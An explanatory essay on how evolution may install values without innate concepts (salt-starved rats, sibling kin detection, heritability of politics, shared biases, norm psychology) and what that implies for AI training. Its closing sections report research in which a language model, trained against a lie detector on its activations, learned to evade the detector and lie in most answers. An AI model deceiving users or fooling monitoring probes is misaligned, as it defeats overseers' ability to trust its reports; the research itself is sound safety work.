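In 2013 the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment in which a learned dislike reversed almost at once. Whenever a certain lever slid into a rat's cage, a tube squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats lose sodium, a condition they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, with no salt water, the rats ran to it and nibbled it.

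A learner that stored only one value for the lever could not have done this. If the lever had a value of −1 from past experience, it would have kept that value until the rat tasted salt in its new condition and found that it was good. The rats must have stored something more specific, such as the expectation of a salty taste. A simple version is

value of the lever = expected saltiness × value of salt in the body's present state

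If the expected saltiness is 1, and sodium loss changes the value of salt from −1 to +1, the value of the lever changes from −1 to +1 without any new learning.

Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, explains this as his two systems working together. The learning system predicts the taste, and the steering system, which monitors the body's sodium, determines whether that taste would be good. The innate circuit therefore needs the output of a predictor trained on signals from the rat's own tongue, not a concept of a lever.

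In later comments on the post, Byrnes corrected several details. The lever never controlled the salt water, so nibbling it was pointless. He now thinks that when something very good seems imminent, the brainstem strengthens whatever the rat is attending to, which here was the lever. He also notes that in other experiments, on incentive learning, rats had to learn from experience in situations where one might expect them to succeed the first time. The sudden reversal may therefore apply to the pull of a cue but not to every action a rat can choose.

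The result shows that evolution can give an animal the right reaction to a situation it has never been in. But the reaction depends on a taste, and the genome can specify where signals from the tongue arrive, whereas no comparable sense organ detects debt.

### How the brain might recognize a sibling

Kinship is more abstract than a snake or a taste. Evolution favours avoiding sex with siblings because inbreeding harms offspring. It also favours helping siblings because they share many of one's genes. But no sense organ detects shared genes. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed in *The architecture of human kin detection* that the brain estimates relatedness from cues and stores the result as a "kinship index" for each familiar person. A higher index makes people more willing to help that person and more disgusted by the thought of sex with them.

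The stronger cue is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. In ancestral groups, a baby in her care was very probably a sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue because they weren't alive when the older ones were born, so they rely on how many years they live with the other child. Lieberman and colleagues argue that these cues must be innate, because a child who had to learn which cues indicate relatedness would first need to know who was related.

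A simplified version of their model has two rules:

1. If a person saw their mother care for the newborn, the kinship index is 1.
2. Otherwise, the index is the number of years they lived together in childhood, divided by 16.

The 16 comes from data in which living together for 14 to 18 years had about the same effect as the stronger cue. Suppose Anna is eight when her brother Ben is born, and she leaves home at 18. Her index for him is 1 from the start, but his index for her reaches only 10 ÷ 16, or about 0.6. Anna should be more willing to help Ben than he is to help her, even though both know they are full siblings.

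Lieberman and colleagues tested the model by surveying more than 600 people, most of them around 20. They measured altruism by asking how many favours people had done for a sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. They also asked how disgusting people would find sexual contact with a sibling. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the years the siblings had lived together. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

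| Measure | Did not have the maternal cue | Had the maternal cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust, as rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |

The second row leaves out women because nearly all of them gave the highest possible rating. Moral judgements of sibling incest between other people showed a similar pattern.

Years lived with a sibling predicted the answers only for people without the maternal cue. People with the cue were more altruistic on average (8.5 against 7.0 on a scale up to 16), however long they had lived with the sibling. If each cue simply added to the response, years together should have mattered in both groups. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain combines the cues into one index that controls both helping and disgust.

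The contrast between the columns may be somewhat exaggerated. The right-hand column includes only people who have the same mother as the sibling and lived with them from the sibling's birth, so it contains no step-siblings and probably few pairs who spent only a short time together. This leaves less variation for years together to explain. But the researchers also tested whether each additional year had a different effect in the two groups, and it did for all three measures in the table. That test is less vulnerable to this problem.

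### Cues or beliefs?

People usually know who their siblings are, and they usually live longer with full siblings than with half- or step-siblings. Years together might therefore predict disgust only because they correlate with beliefs about kinship. Lieberman and colleagues tested this in younger siblings. They found that years together still predicted disgust when they controlled for beliefs, but beliefs did not predict disgust when they controlled for years together.

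Altruism was more strongly correlated with beliefs than with years of living together. The correlation with beliefs was 0.29 after the researchers controlled for years together, while the correlation with years was 0.12, just short of statistical significance, after they controlled for beliefs. So the article's general conclusion that living together matters more than belief fits the results for disgust but not for altruism.

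Step- and adoptive siblings provide another test, because they know they aren't related. Among younger siblings in this group, years together correlated with altruism at 0.38 and with men's disgust at 0.47. These figures come from just 22 and 16 pairs, so the true correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.7 or higher. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that living together prevails over the belief about relatedness, but the test can't show this because everyone in the group had the same belief. It can show only that living together still has an effect when people know they aren't related. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also reports that living together has more influence than genetic relatedness.

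The maternal cue is even harder to separate from belief. The survey didn't record what anyone had seen. It counted the cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling from birth and was certain that they had the same mother, so a belief is part of the measure. The cue predicted older siblings' altruism better than either of those two components did, and it still predicted altruism after the researchers controlled for beliefs and for years lived together. But nearly all the older siblings who lacked the cue had a step-sibling or a half-sibling with a different mother, and such families may differ in other ways.

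In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (2016), Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues looked for the same pattern in about 800 people from California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village in Dominica. They measured only altruism, which in the village included willingness to serve part of a sibling's jail sentence. The correlation between altruism and years together ranged from 0.19 to 0.63 among people without the maternal cue, and was never above zero among people with it. The interaction between the two cues was statistically significant in five of the six samples and marginal in Argentina, where nearly everyone's answers were close to the maximum.

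Seeing one's father care for a newborn made no detectable difference, although some of the comparisons had very few people. The relatedness people reported still predicted altruism after Sznycer and colleagues controlled for the two cues, so people must also use other information, possibly including their beliefs. The replication is also not fully independent. Lieberman co-wrote it, and one California sample has exactly the same average age and spread of ages as the 2007 altruism sample, so it may include some of the same people.

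A separate team found the same pattern in Finland. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2021), in *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, used a large survey of the general population and compared siblings within families, which removes many differences between families. When the maternal cue was absent, siblings who had lived together longer had more contact, felt closer and helped each other more as adults. When it was present, their relationships were good regardless of how long they had lived together.

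There is less evidence of this kind for sexual aversion. Sznycer and colleagues describe what may be the best of it, a 2014 experiment that recorded the facial muscle activity of Belgian women as they imagined sexual acts with their brothers. Women who had lived longer with an older brother showed a stronger disgust response. This measure at least doesn't depend on what people are willing to report.

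### Unrelated children who grow up together

The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that growing up together reduces attraction, and researchers call this the Westermarck effect. The classic evidence comes from children who grew up like siblings but knew they were not related.

On Israeli kibbutzim, small groups of children of about the same age used to live together in communal houses. In a study of nearly 2,800 marriages, Joseph Shepher found only 14 between members of the same group. This low number doesn't prove aversion, because the groups were small and their members met many other possible partners during military service. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed adults who had grown up in such groups, many recalled attraction or indifference rather than aversion.

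In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl and raised her with their son to marry him later. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. This is stronger evidence than the kibbutz marriages because the families wanted these couples to have children. But the marriages also had low status, and the adopted girls often had hard childhoods, either of which could have harmed the marriages. Wolf's best reply was that fertility was lowest when the girl had been adopted very young, while the marriage would have had low status whatever her age at adoption.

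The effect of early adoption suggests a critical period, as in imprinting. Lieberman and colleagues explain it differently, proposing that a boy who sees his mother care for an adopted baby gets the stronger cue. Among people without that cue, they found that total years together predicted most of their measures better than the age at which the siblings began living together. But the two are so closely related that this is hard to establish. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, reports evidence for a sensitive period. Among men without the maternal cue, those within about three years of their sister's age had a stronger aversion to sibling incest.

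Other results fit the theory less well. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* studied women's reactions to stories about incest and found that years living with a sister predicted disgust but years living with a brother did not. The theory predicts the opposite, since only a brother would pose a risk of inbreeding for a woman. The sample was small, so the result casts doubt on the theory but doesn't refute it. *An experimental test of the Westermarck effect* examined whether the aversion extends to strangers who look like a sibling. Women found faces that resembled their brothers less attractive than average, but men found faces that resembled their sisters more attractive. *Beyond Westermarck* objects that growing up together can't explain why people avoid incest with relatives they did not grow up with. Some other cue, or the taboo itself, must explain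 those cases.

### Does any of this require an abstract concept?

The sibling circuit would have to pick out one's own mother, notice that she is caring for a newborn, and keep a separate record for each child in the household. It would also have to keep each record attached to the same person from infancy to adulthood. These tasks would require much more than a detector wired to the eyes.

Known kinds of proxies could do some of this. A process like imprinting could identify the mother, and a baby's cry or smell could indicate a newborn. The separate record for each child is harder to explain. One of Byrnes's predictors could keep these records if an innate signal came on whenever another child was present during parental care. Each day would then strengthen the connection from the cells representing that child. This is a guess, since Lieberman and colleagues inferred the kinship index from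 surveys and nobody has located it in the brain.

None of these steps requires the genome to locate the concept "sister" or "genetic relative". If the Taiwanese results reflect aversion, they are evidence against a mechanism that does, because a circuit that responded to the concept should not have activated in couples who knew they weren't related. The theory also implies that siblings raised apart will feel no aversion from this source when they meet as adults, even after learning that they are related.

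The other cases need only simple sensory input. A chick's head-and-neck detector, a newborn's response to face-like patterns and a detector for snake-like shapes all use simple visual features, and the rats' reaction depends on taste. These cases are compatible with Turner's claim, but they are weak evidence that the genome never accesses an abstract concept. Researchers can study imprinting and salt hunger in detail because they can control what an animal sees or tastes. An innate response to the thought of death would be much harder to test this way, so its absence from these experiments is little reason to think it doesn't exist.

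## If values and biases are shared and heritable, must the genome contain them?

Identical twins usually resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, even in how religious or conservative they are. This suggests that genes influence some abstract attitudes. In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such findings to criticize shard theory, an account of human values that Turner and the computer scientist Quintin Pope had published the month before. According to shard theory, people learn most of their values through fairly simple innate rewards that strengthen some thoughts and actions over others.

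Miller thought this came too close to the idea of the mind as a blank slate. He argued that every psychological trait that differs between people and that researchers can measure reliably is at least partly heritable, including values. These are some of his main figures:

| What researchers measured | Heritability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 17,804 human traits, on average, in a 2015 review of twin studies | 0.49 |
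| Political values | about 0.4 |
| The "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion | about 0.4 |
| Intelligence in infancy | about 0.2 |
| Intelligence in adulthood | about 0.8 |
| Behaviour of non-human animals, on average, across 476 estimates | 0.24 |

Miller also listed religiosity, moral intuitions, tastes in food and investing habits as heritable. He added that growing up in the same household typically makes little difference to how similar people are. He argued that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth, heritability should fall as people gain experience, but the heritability of intelligence rises.

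### What does heritability measure?

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some group of people, that goes with genetic differences between them:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Researchers can estimate heritability without knowing which genes matter, because identical twins share essentially all their genetic variants and fraternal twins share about half of those that differ between people. Let *A* be the share of the variance due to genes and *C* the share due to growing up in the same home. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

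identical twins: *r*₁ = *A* + *C*

fraternal twins: *r*₂ = *A*/2 + *C*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *A*/2, so *A* = 2 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂). If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on a questionnaire about politics and fraternal twins at 0.3, the heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The shared home accounts for 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 comes from everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors in the questionnaire.

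The model's assumptions can be wrong in ways that make heritability look too low or too high. People often marry someone with similar politics, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the relevant variants, which leads the formula to underestimate heritability. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, the formula may overestimate it. Genes and homes can also interact. For example, a gene might make children absorb whatever politics they hear at dinner. Identical twins would both absorb it or both ignore it, and the formula would count all of this extra similarity as genetic. Researchers still disagree about how much such effects matter, and readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debate them in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*.

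We would learn little about how genes build a trait even from a perfect estimate of its heritability. Nearly everyone has two legs because of a genetic programme that works in almost every embryo. But suppose that in a city of a million people, 2,000 have lost a leg through accident or illness and 20 were born without one because of a rare gene. Genetic differences then account for only about 1% of the variation in the number of legs. So a trait can depend entirely on genes and have a heritability close to zero. Moore and Shenk (2016) warn that the technical term "heritability" has very little to do with genetic inheritance, although most people would assume the two mean the same thing.

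A trait can also be heritable without the genome containing a circuit for it. Playing basketball is probably heritable, as one of Miller's readers suggested, because tall people are more likely to take it up. Miller co-wrote a 2012 study on the heritability of talking and texting on mobile phones. Nobody thinks the genome contains a circuit for texting, so high heritability can't show that it contains one for political conservatism.

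Twin studies find that the shared home has a small effect, but most of them compare people who grew up in the same country at about the same time. A study of Danish twins can't detect the effect of growing up in Denmark, because all of them did. Culture could therefore strongly influence what the average person values and still explain few of the differences among the people studied.

### Can simple rewards explain heritable politics?

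Before Miller raised his objection, Turner had answered a similar one from a reader who thought twin studies showed that biases are partly "hardcoded". Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution had little reason to build a circuit for mathematics. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how their cells are connected before learning starts. Pope likewise said that genes probably explain about half the variation in people's values, and that shard theory concerns how genes have this effect.

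Suppose people differ genetically in how rewarding they find novelty, and those who enjoy it more tend to become more favourable to immigration. Let the variance in attitudes to immigration be 10, of which 4 comes from these genetic differences, 1 from the shared home and 5 from other experiences. Identical twins share the first two sources, so their correlation is (4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Fraternal twins share only half of the genetic part, so their correlation is (2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.3. These are the same correlations as in the questionnaire about politics, and the heritability is again 0.4.

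Suppose instead that everyone has an innate circuit that detects thoughts about immigration, and that genes determine how strongly it reacts. If differences in this strength also contribute 4 of the 10 units of variance, the twin correlations are again 0.5 and 0.3, so we cannot use the twin study to distinguish between the two mechanisms.

Innate rewards can also explain why heritability might rise with age. Pope pointed out that an innate reward acts throughout life. An artificial agent trained by reinforcement behaves randomly at first, and its reward function affects its behavior more as training continues. In Byrnes's example, Alice's innate rewards incline her towards authoritarian politics. As a sheltered child she may never hear an argument for such politics, but as an adult she is likely to hear one that appeals to her. Byrnes also expects some innate rewards to change as the body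 matures, most obviously at puberty.

These replies show that heritable values don't refute shard theory, but they do less to explain those values. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know what kind of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism. Pope said that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Since the theory would fit almost any result from a twin study, the actual results give it little support.

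Miller also made an argument that doesn't depend on heritability. Turner had said that the genome can't scan a brain for the concept of death, and Miller replied that it doesn't scan a spine or a heart either, yet evolution still produced them. But a spine doesn't pose the addressing problem, because its cells get their positions from chemical signals that are much the same in every embryo.

But Miller also made a better version of the argument. Development can rely on surroundings that stay the same from one generation to the next. Lungs grow properly only in air with the right gases, yet we don't usually say that they learn their structure from the air. Similarly, a brain might reliably develop a fear of death because every child grows up among people, accidents and illness. Turner accepts that evolution can produce reliable results this way. His essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible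 to the genome*, is only about whether the genome can specify values and biases directly, and his views and Miller's were fairly close by the end of their exchange.

Miller and Turner still differed over how much the wiring problem constrains evolution. Miller thought it can't matter much, since animals respond so well to predators, mates and offspring. Turner replied with a hypothetical case in which frogs learn to recognize a dangerous undercurrent that has no simple visible sign. Evolution might be unable to attach fear to it, and biologists would probably never notice, because they study the fears that frogs have. Turner's warning against counting only evolution's successes is fair, but showing that the constraint is severe would require examples of such failures.

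### Looking for a gene with one effect

A reader of Turner's essay proposed looking for a gene that changes one attitude and nothing else. That test could separate these mechanisms better than a twin study. A gene that made novelty more rewarding should affect travel and friendships as well as politics, while one that acted only on an immigration detector might not affect travel or friendships.

The test would require genetic data and a wide range of measurements from a very large number of people. As Miller notes, most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits. The second fact is only weak evidence that genes mostly act on general processes, because a gene that helps build a specific innate circuit may also be active elsewhere in the body.

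Small effects also make it easy to conclude wrongly that a variant affects only one trait. Suppose a variant affects five traits, and a study has a 20% chance of detecting each effect. If the chances are independent, the study will detect exactly one effect about 41% of the time, and the variant will seem to affect only that trait. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the other effects are close to zero, which takes far more data than failing to detect them. In 2022 Miller agreed with a reader that there were not yet very good genetic studies of this kind on political, religious and moral views.

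The test also requires a gene that varies between people, so it could not reveal a detector that everyone shares. Most of the biases Turner discussed are very widespread, so studying them requires a different kind of evidence.

### Three ways to get the same bias

Nearly everyone could make the same mistake without the genome containing a rule that produces it. The mistake could come from limits on what a brain can compute, or most learners might pick up the habit behind it because that habit works well in ordinary circumstances. These explanations can overlap with a genetic one, since genes affect both the brain's limits and how it learns.

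Framing effects show how a limit could be enough to produce a shared bias. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die under the second. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

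Suppose people feel each extra life less than the one before, so that the value of saving *n* lives is √*n* and the value of losing them is −√*n*:

| Description | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3 |

As in the experiment, the certain option has the higher value in the first row and the gamble has the higher value in the second. The square root is only an illustration, though Kahneman and Tversky's theory uses a curve of similar shape. Such a curve could arise because brain cells can send only a limited range of signals. If a cell can fire at most a few hundred times a second, it can't respond in proportion to both 1 and 1,000,000, so its responses to large numbers have to be squeezed together. This explanation doesn't need the detector of decisions about probabilities that Turner said a built-in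 framing effect would require.

The sunk cost fallacy might instead be learned. A person who has spent eight hours on a ten-hour job has two hours left, so past work is usually a good reason to expect to finish soon. Someone could learn to keep going in such cases, then apply the same habit to a hopeless job that needs another ten hours. Nearly everyone has tasks that get closer to completion with effort, so nearly everyone could learn the habit.

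Animal experiments offer some evidence that the sunk cost bias doesn't depend on human culture. In 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and people were more likely to keep waiting for a reward the longer they had already waited, even when the time remaining was the same. But in 2022 Torben Ott and colleagues showed that simulated agents that ignore sunk costs can produce the same pattern. An agent that values the reward highly on a given day will wait longer, so the agents still waiting after a long time are mostly those that would have stayed anyway. Even if the effect is real, the three species could have either inherited the same rule or learned the same habit.

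To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to study people who have the same kind of brain but lack the experience that supposedly teaches the bias. Such people are hard to find for the sunk cost bias, but researchers have come close for one visual illusion.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has arrowheads that point inwards, with fins that extend beyond the line. The second line looks longer to most people who grew up in Europe or North America, even after they measure both.

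In the 1950s and 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits organized tests of this and other illusions on 1,878 people. The sample covered 12 places in Africa and one in the Philippines, as well as Americans and white South Africans. They measured how much longer the line with ordinary arrowheads had to be before it looked equal to the other line. Adults in Evanston, Illinois, needed a difference of about 20%, while San foragers in the Kalahari needed almost none.

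Segall and his colleagues suggested that people learn the illusion from "carpentered" surroundings, where a line with fins that spread outwards is often the far corner of a room, and a line with fins that fold back is often the near edge of a box or building. If two lines look equally long but one is further away, the further one must be longer. People who live among right angles would learn to correct for distance in this way, and would do the same when looking at a flat drawing. If this is right, a bias that seems built into human vision depends on the architecture around people.

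Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this account in 2025. They pointed out that many other animals, including fish and birds, experience the illusion, and that it persists when curves or dots replace the straight lines. It also occurs by touch, even in people born blind. They argued that the old cross-cultural results are inconsistent, and that differences in how fieldworkers ran the tests could explain some of the variation.

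The most direct evidence they cite comes from India, where Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children and teenagers who were born blind from cataracts. They saw the illusion within two days of surgery, too soon to have learned it by looking at rooms. The group was small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the carpentered-world theory unless the children had learned the relevant correction by touch.

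Culture could still affect the strength of the illusion. The gap between 20% and almost zero is large, and the results from nine children in India don't account for it. If the old measurements are roughly right, experience may strengthen or weaken an effect that can arise without it.

An illusion that appears without visual learning still doesn't need its own innate rule. One proposed explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that the visual system blurs the end of each line together with its fins. Suppose two lines are both 10 cm long, one with fins centred 1 cm beyond its ends and the other with fins centred 1 cm inside them. If the brain places each end halfway between its true position and the centre of the fins, the lines will seem to be 11 cm and 9 cm long. The genome would only have to build a visual system that averages nearby features, which is useful for many other purposes. In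 2013 Astrid Zeman and colleagues found the illusion in a computer model of object recognition that nobody had designed to produce it.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a good example of a shared bias that probably has no dedicated circuit. It is weaker evidence about how the sunk cost bias arises, because visual information enters the brain at places the genome can predict, whereas recognizing a sunk cost requires a learned understanding of what one has spent.

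### Do people inherit a psychology for norms?

Every known society has norms, or standards for what people should and shouldn't do. Their content varies enormously, from what to wear to whom one may marry, so even researchers who favour an innate explanation generally think people learn most of it. They disagree about whether people also inherit special mechanisms for learning and enforcing norms.

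Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people have two innate mechanisms for norms. One detects signs of a norm and infers what it requires. The other stores the norm and motivates people to follow it and to punish those who don't. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) sets out the main evidence for this view before arguing against it. Norms appear in every society and matter greatly for cooperation, and children pick them up early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game differently from how an adult played it, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between other people. Adults also follow norms when they have nothing to gain. For example, they tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

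Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, accepts that norms are universal and important but proposes a different origin for the psychology behind them. In her view, people genetically inherit only general processes, such as learning from reward, which serve many purposes in many species. The more deliberate part of norm psychology, which lets people think and talk about what someone ought to do, is a "cognitive gadget" that children assemble from reasoning and their understanding of other minds as they interact with the people around them. Cultures whose gadgets worked better would have tended to pass them on, so natural selection could have shaped norm psychology through culture without it being encoded in genes.

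The evidence for innateness is also compatible with learning. Cooking is found in every society, and people learn it from each other, so a value found in every society could be learned too. A three-year-old who corrects a puppet has spent three years hearing adults correct children. Someone who tips a stranger may be acting on a habit that earlier approval rewarded, much as a rat keeps pressing a lever for a while after the food has stopped.

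Sripada and Stich's model also has a version of the addressing problem. Its first mechanism has to recognize that a norm exists, and "norm" is an abstract concept. The mechanism could use a sensory proxy, such as an angry face or voice directed at someone who has just done something. But then an innate reaction to anger, combined with ordinary learning, might explain much of what they attribute to special machinery, and the two theories would differ less.

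Heyes presents her account as an unproven alternative to the innate one, and proposes a "poverty-wealth scheme" for testing them against each other. Researchers would examine whether children's experience is too poor to teach them an ability or rich enough to do so. If children who had rarely seen anyone enforce a norm still developed normative protest at the usual age, that would count strongly against her account. If the timing closely followed how much correction and discussion they had heard, that would support it, though children with innate machinery would also need some experience to learn their society's norms.

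If norm psychology is in the genes, each generation will have the capacity for it whatever adults do. But if Heyes is right, parents, teachers and lawyers pass on the ability to grasp rules as well as the rules themselves, so a society could lose some of that ability by not teaching it.

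## What does the genome's method imply for training AI systems?

If evolution gets people to care about things they have yet to learn about, AI developers might be able to copy its method. What they could copy depends on which of Turner's three possibilities is true.

If the genome can find learned concepts and people could work out its method, developers could write code in advance to find whatever concept of a tree an AI system eventually learns, and attach a reward to that concept. Turner doubts that the genome has such a method.

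Developers gain very little from knowing the genome's method if people can't reuse it. Gao says this applies to his own proposal, finding concepts by example.

If Turner is right that the genome can't find most concepts, people come to care about things like their families and dogs without the genome first finding those concepts. He therefore expects that developers can guide an AI system's values indirectly too, without first finding the system's concepts. Human values show that indirect methods can work, but they don't show which rewards developers should use.

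### Can crude signals produce dependable values?

Pope, who shares Turner's optimism, also finds hope in how much people vary in caring about others. Suppose someone ranks 1,024 randomly chosen people by this trait and picks the top one. This takes only 10 bits of selection, because halving the group ten times leaves one person, but that person will probably care far more than average. By contrast, picking the best of 1,024 people at flying by flapping their arms would achieve nothing, because nobody can do it. Pope infers that making a human-like learner more caring can't be very hard, or people would vary much less in how much they care.

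If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,024 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, which for height would mean a man roughly two metres tall. But finding that person requires a perfect measure of caring. If scores on a test have a correlation of 0.5 with actual caring, the top scorer will on average be only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, because some high scorers will just be good at the test.

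A reader of Turner's essay argued that agents picked at random from all possible agents would vary even more than people do, but probably none of them would care about anyone. Variation therefore helps only if the group already contains many agents who care about others. Human learning produces such a group, but whether AI training does is an open question.

Evolution also had a lower standard to meet. Some people choose celibacy and some care about nobody, but the species continues as long as enough people have children. A developer whose system could do great harm would want a much lower failure rate. One commenter suggested building many AI systems of similar power, so that a well-meaning majority could restrain the rest, but called the idea "probably bad". The plan works only if the systems go wrong independently. If each of 101 systems independently has an 80% chance of turning out well,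 a good majority is practically certain. But if the 101 systems are copies of one model, there is a 20% chance that all are bad.

### Would developers have to build social drives?

Byrnes is less optimistic. If people care about each other because of particular social drives, such as the one he proposes for compassion and spite, a system without those drives might learn to want quite different things. Developers would therefore have to find out what those drives are and build something like them.

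Adam Marblestone, who wrote the essay on Byrnes in Asterisk, argues that neuroscientists should look for these drives. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third. In 2019 the AI researcher Rich Sutton described a "bitter lesson", that simple methods with huge computing power do better than hand-crafted details. Marblestone hopes for a "sweet lesson" from neuroscience, that brains contain innate teachers and people can learn from how they teach.

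Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. Researchers could also ask which innate signals a brain needs before it can learn a concept such as friendliness. This work has begun in mice, where Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. Marblestone also takes seriously a suggestion by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who became more hopeful about alignment because maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a far more intelligent mother. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks it could become a real, if speculative, research programme.

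Songbirds show that an innate reward system can use a learned standard. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, which the genome can't contain, and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without changing it.

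Marblestone expects this research to need very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and he cautions that even a perfect understanding of the brain might not show how to steer a superintelligence. The research's usefulness also depends on whether advanced AI will resemble the brain. Byrnes expects that it will, because he thinks large language models (LLMs) won't become generally intelligent. Marblestone accepts that if they can, Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety.

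Even the right drives might not be enough. A commenter on *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* objected that people also spend 30 to 50 years negotiating with others, caring for them and facing their judgement, and that this experience is very hard to reproduce. Language models get a second-hand version of it from human writing. Pope thinks that current models get their values much more from training data than from their architecture. If so, copying human drives is less urgent for language models than for the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind. But a model can learn from novels how compassionate people behave without acquiring a lasting concern for anyone.

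### What if the system's concepts become alien?

Gao doubts that finding concepts by example would still work in very capable systems, because they may stop using human concepts. People treat a coin toss as a 50–50 chance because they can't calculate how the coin will land. A system that could model the air currents and the coin's spin would have little use for the idea of chance here. It might also replace human concepts of people or happiness with more detailed ones, or with broader ones that no human has thought of. Ten examples might be enough to pick out "tree" in a human brain, but they might match something quite different in such a system.

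One critic replied that people who learn quantum physics don't lose their morals. Pope suggests this is because a learner has many overlapping ways of describing the world and uses whichever suits the situation. A physicist rarely thinks of her son as a collection of particles, so her love for him never has to attach to that description. Gao pointed out that people sometimes do have a moral crisis when physics makes them doubt free will. He also thinks very different minds might converge on the same natural concepts, which would make the problem easier. We can't settle this disagreement with evidence from people, because they still have human brains however much physics they learn.

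### Using a network's own concepts as a training signal

Unlike the genome, developers can inspect a network at any point in training. A common tool is a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognize a concept in the network's activations (the activity of its units). This resembles Gao's idea of finding a concept by example. Developers can then reward or penalize the network based on what the probe detects.

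One reason to try this is that different internal processes can produce the same words, and a reward based only on the words gives them the same score. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls this problem "textual reward aliasing". The paper's reward model scores signals from the network's attention, the mechanism by which the network draws on earlier parts of a text.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model makes up. They worked with Gemma 3, an open model from Google:

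1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to check claims in Gemma's answers.
2. Probes learned from these results to recognize likely false claims from Gemma's activations.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and Gemma received a higher reward for a better score.

The full system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims without help. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into its answers as it wrote, which made the text that followed more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. This version also generated 32 possible corrections each time and used the probes to choose among them. Gemma without the additional training, but with the same flags and inserted corrections, made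 roughly 30% fewer hallucinations, so much of the benefit came from using probes as monitors.

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. Gemma still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it didn't avoid errors by saying less. But the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Gemini also graded the final results, so its mistakes may affect both the training and the evaluation.

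Prasad and colleagues found almost no sign that training had spoiled the reward probes, which chose equally good corrections whether they were applied to the trained model's activations or the original's. One likely reason is that the probes were applied during training to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text Gemma wrote. Gemma could therefore earn a reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. Training also lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers warn that a model trained for longer might learn to fool the probes.

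### When the model learns to evade the probe

A model did learn to fool a probe in an earlier experiment. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector from the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used it to help label about 65,000 examples, each with an honest answer and a lie. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI assistant about recent problems, and the assistant either admits that it recommended unsuitable content to children or denies it.

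Cundy and Gleave assumed that users like a lie better than the truth unless they notice it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They then trained the model by two methods. With the first, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the ones that score best. With the second, DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't try out its own. These are three of the results:

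| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

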